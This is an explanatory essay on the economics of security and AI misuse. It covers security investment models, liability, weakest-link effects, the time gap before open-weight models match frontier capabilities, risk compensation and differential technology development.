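The UK institute expects safeguards mainly to gain time. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so other developers will eventually be able to build one without safeguards. Until then, strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models create an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders can prepare, for example by repairing software as Project Glasswing's partners do. In biology the buffer may already be short, since open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones,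 and the most cautious open-weight model still answered more than half of SecureBio's hazardous questions.

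## What decides whether security keeps pace

Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in Firefox in a single month. Maintainers of other open-source software, by contrast, have patched fewer than one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Technical difficulty explains only part of such differences. Whether security keeps pace with capability also depends on who pays for protection, how quickly the capability spreads, how people behave once they feel safer, and which technologies arrive first.

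### How much protection a company will buy

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, model a company deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of data, such as a customer list. Without extra security, an attack succeeds with probability v. L is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the probability of success, quickly at first and then more slowly. In one family of cases it falls to

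S = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how well the spending works. The company should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one more dollar of expected loss.

Suppose that the expected loss is $4 million, β is 1, and the first million dollars of security halves the loss. Suppose too that a breach costs outsiders, such as customers whose identities are stolen, eight times as much as it costs the company. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and total costs include security spending.

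| Security spending | Company's expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Total cost to the company | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 32.0 | 4.0 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 12.0 |

The company does best by spending $1 million, because a second million would save it only about $0.7 million. Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss in this family and one other. When β is 1, the limit is 25 percent, which is the share the company spends here.

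The best amount to spend on security, counting everyone's losses, is $5 million. That is more than the company would expect to lose with no security at all, so a company that considers only its own losses won't spend that much, however well it is run.

The 37 percent limit holds only under certain conditions. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a review of the model, reports that mathematicians have extended the limit to many other cases but other researchers have found exceptions. The original proof assumes that every extra dollar adds a little protection. But if the only protection on sale costs $900,000 and removes an expected loss of $1 million, it is worth buying even though it costs 90 percent of the loss. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, so the limit does not apply to spending on pandemics.

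Under the same formula, if the expected loss in the example rises from $4 million to $16 million, the company's best level of spending rises from $1 million to $3 million, and the remaining loss rises from $2 million to $4 million. A fourfold increase in inherent risk therefore doubles residual risk, an elasticity of 0.5. For other values of β, the elasticity is 1/(β + 1), which is always above zero. In Gordon and Loeb's other family, the remaining loss stays level as the potential damage grows. A company that spends the best amount for itself can thus achieve relative decoupling, but its losses will not fall unless security also becomes more effective per dollar. In the example, α would have to grow more than fourfold to bring the remaining loss below the original $2 million.

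### Making the right people pay

Making the company pay for outsiders' losses would give it a reason to spend the full $5 million. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* compares American and British banks. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that complaints wouldn't be taken seriously and became careless. Two countries are a small sample, but the case suggests that spending is a poor measure of security when the spender doesn't bear the loss.

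Liability has limits too. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) studies software that both the seller and its customers can help protect. If the seller pays for all damage, it spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage. A minimum standard combined with partial liability can work better than full liability. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. A DNA supplier with $10 million in assets can lose no more than $10 million, however many people its mistake kills.

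### The weakest link

Protection often depends on the efforts of many organizations. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models several ways those efforts can combine, and Anderson and Moore illustrate them with a medieval city. If champions settle the city's wars by single combat, its safety depends on its best knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on everyone's combined effort. In a siege where each family guards one stretch of the wall, it depends on the laziest family.

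During a siege, no family gains by building its stretch of the wall higher than the lowest one. This weakest-link problem comes mainly from differences between members. When members differ, a larger group does worse because it is more likely to include someone who finds the work especially costly. If each organization has a 1 percent chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is about 10 percent in a group of ten and 63 percent in a group of 100. But Varian finds that if all members have the same costs and benefits, a larger group is no less reliable, and its members have reason to make the effort that would be best for everyone.

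*The Weakest Link Fallacy*, a short essay, objects that engineers do not build secure systems as chains. They add redundancy, as they do in planes, so that one failure is not fatal. This is right when an attacker must get through every layer, but redundancy does not help when the attacker can choose a less protected route, such as buying from a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders.

Where attackers can choose the weakest defender, raising the lowest standard does more good than improving the best one. Varian shows that a negligence rule can do this. A court or regulator sets a required level of care, and anyone who falls below it must pay for the others' losses if the system fails. Within a single company, Anderson and Moore suggest hiring fewer but more competent programmers, since one careless programmer can introduce a serious flaw, and more software testers, since the results of testing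 add up.

Varian also considers an attacker who can increase the chance of failure. Each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it has at stake. Suppose a unit costs each side $1, the defender has $100 at stake, and the attacker stands to gain $20. The defender's ratio of cost to stake is 0.01 and the attacker's is 0.05, so the defender can make the attacker give up. If a new tool cuts the attacker's cost to 10 cents, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.005, and the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. If the defender then gets the same tool, its ratio falls to 0.001 and the attacker gives up again. In this model, a tool that helps both sides equally is dangerous mainly while only the attacker has it.

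### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

With AI, defenders often get new tools first, because the best models are usually closed and open-weight models take some months to match them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that governments should use this delay, or "adaptation buffer", as well as they can rather than try to permanently stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

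Her argument rests on the falling cost of matching a given level of performance, even as each year's best model costs more to train than the last. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule for the most advanced systems therefore covers a few large developers, but one for a specific dangerous ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year.

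Toner contrasts this with nuclear weapons. Guarding uranium still works because the amount a bomb needs has not kept falling. If that amount kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Cheaper computing also helps the leading developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more people afford a given ability, from a performance effect, which lets people get greater ability from the same budget. The developers with the largest budgets will therefore usually reach a dangerous ability first, which gives defenders some warning if those developers share what they find.

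Estimates of the buffer's length vary by ability. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months overall since January. The gap seems longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months on October 16. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so Epoch AI's later figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

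Overall scores may understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, more easily than to a private one.

A given ability also gets cheaper to use. The UK institute compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, which came out five months later and performed about as well on short cybersecurity tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro for the same money. These costs are based on advertised prices, and V4-Pro did much worse on long attacks with many steps.

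### What defenders can finish in time

The table compares a buffer of six months with the time that some of the defensive work described earlier takes.

| Task | Time needed | Possible in six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one serious software flaw | About two weeks | Yes |
| Develop a vaccine against a new disease | 100 days (target), about 330 days (Covid-19) | Only at the target speed |
| Bring the new US policy on DNA screening into full force | About 11 months | No |
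| Clear the backlog of flaws that Anthropic has reported | Nearly four years at the recent pace | No |
| Replace old public-key cryptography in US agencies | About nine years under the June 2026 schedule | No |

Six months is enough for a well-staffed organization with a few repairs to make, but most of the larger tasks must start before anyone has built the dangerous model. Anthropic gave defenders its Mythos model in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, the defenders' head start ended in October or November, with most of the reported flaws still unpatched. It may have lasted longer, because Mythos was an unusually large advance and the UK institute cautions that past gaps do not show how soon open-weight models will match it.

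To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay open releases of new capabilities and that researchers forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing how much models help novices. Secrecy shortens the buffer because, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out, the useful time starts only when developers tell governments about a capability. If a company uses a closed model privately for six months before telling governments, and an open-weight model matches it ten months after it was built, defenders have only four months to prepare.

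Much of the security work doesn't require control over AI models. Bernardi and colleagues divide this work into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them, and repairing the damage. For example, a company can protect itself against personalized scam emails by hiding its employees' contact details, training staff to spot the emails, and limiting what any one account can reach. It can also plant false documents among the real ones to make stolen files less useful. Unlike refusals by AI models, these measures don't interfere with helpful uses of AI.

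Toner still expects defenders to struggle if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

### Safer cars and riskier driving

A safety measure can achieve less than engineers predict because people respond to it by taking more risks, an effect called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the seat belts and other devices that the government had required since the 1960s. Peltzman found no such reduction in deaths. Some of his data suggested that the devices had saved people inside cars, but that drivers had also taken more risks, causing more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

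Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as their seat belt laws changed. They found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it made drivers careless. Studies of antilock brakes support Peltzman more strongly. In an experiment with Munich taxis, drivers of cabs with antilock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as drivers of cabs without them. Clifford Winston and colleagues (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries among drivers in Washington State, which suggests that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips.

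In a 2000 review, the traffic safety researcher James Hedlund suggested that such differences arise because people compensate more for a safety measure when they notice it, when it affects how they act, when they can gain from taking more risk, and when nobody controls their behavior. Drivers can feel better brakes and use them to arrive sooner, but they can't feel a stronger car frame. If Hedlund is right, compensation should also be weaker in airlines than on the roads, because pilots must follow detailed procedures.

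Complete compensation would take a large change in behavior. The US road safety agency estimates that a seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45 percent. Drivers would need to have 82 percent more equally severe crashes to cancel that benefit, since 1 / 0.55 is about 1.82. But even slight compensation can harm people the belt doesn't protect. If drivers had 10 percent more of these crashes, their own risk would still be about 40 percent lower, while the risk to pedestrians would be 10 percent higher.

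Long-term road data give little support to the idea that people always restore the old level of danger after safety improves. Annual road deaths in the United States fell from about 44,500 in 1975 to 36,400 in 2019, while the distance driven grew to about two and a half times its 1975 level. The elasticity of deaths with respect to distance is roughly −0.2, which is absolute decoupling, although better roads, emergency care and laws against drunk driving also contributed.

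There is much less evidence about the size of the effect for other dual-use technologies. Dismissing an automated system's reviewers, as the owners did in the earlier example, is risk compensation, and so is putting more valuable data online because encryption seems strong. Neither is necessarily a mistake, since people benefit from the extra use. But a forecast of residual risk that assumes unchanged behavior will probably be too low.

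### Developing protection first

People can also influence which technologies come first, which the growth models leave out. In 2002, Bostrom advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he called differential technological development. Suppose a new technology brings a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe until a defense is ready. If the defense arrives ten years after the technology, the total chance is about 10 percent. Speeding up the defense by five years, or delaying the technology by five years, cuts that to about 5 percent.

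In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research funders and governments. They recommend favoring technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend against it or replace it. For example, software that screens DNA orders makes gene synthesis safer, air filters defend against pathogens, and low-enriched fuel replaces the weapons-usable uranium in research reactors. Funders can favor such work even when they cannot stop the risky work, which helps when many countries compete.

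Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related strategy called defensive acceleration in 2023. He emphasizes speeding up protection more than slowing anything down, and he favors defenses that do not concentrate power in a government or company. The strategy therefore appeals to people who fear the surveillance that Bostrom considered for the worst cases.

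An essay on the blog The Course Correct objects that technologies have no fixed offensive or defensive character. The balance depends on who is fighting whom, for what, and where, and even on which of two rivals attacks. Suppose attacking costs three times as much as defending when country A attacks country B, but only a sixth as much as defending when B attacks A. The product of these two ratios is 0.5, and a product below 1 means both countries have a comparative advantage in attacking.

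A defense can also make a different attack easier. In the essay's main example, a country builds impenetrable walls against one neighbor. Another neighbor has contagious biological weapons but never dared to use them, because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. The example is invented and would fail if people still crossed the border, so it shows that a defense can backfire but not that this is common. Missile defense is a real case. A country that could stop most incoming missiles might hope to strike first and survive the retaliation, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defenses by treaty in 1972.

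The objection is strongest for rival states and much weaker where the roles of attacker and defender are fixed. Cleaner indoor air gives no advantage to a natural flu virus and little to a lone terrorist. The essay accepts this and supports "careful defensive steering", alongside alliances and institutions that can investigate threats. In 2025 Buterin also supported two measures beyond defenses, liability for harm done with AI and a way to temporarily cut the world's available computing power in an emergency.

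Both sides could therefore agree on a test of who would use a technology and against whom. Vaccines available to everyone protect potential victims, but a secret vaccine could help a government use the disease as a weapon. Tools that find software flaws help both attackers and defenders, so inventing them earlier isn't enough to make them safe. Who gets access to them first matters more than the order of invention.
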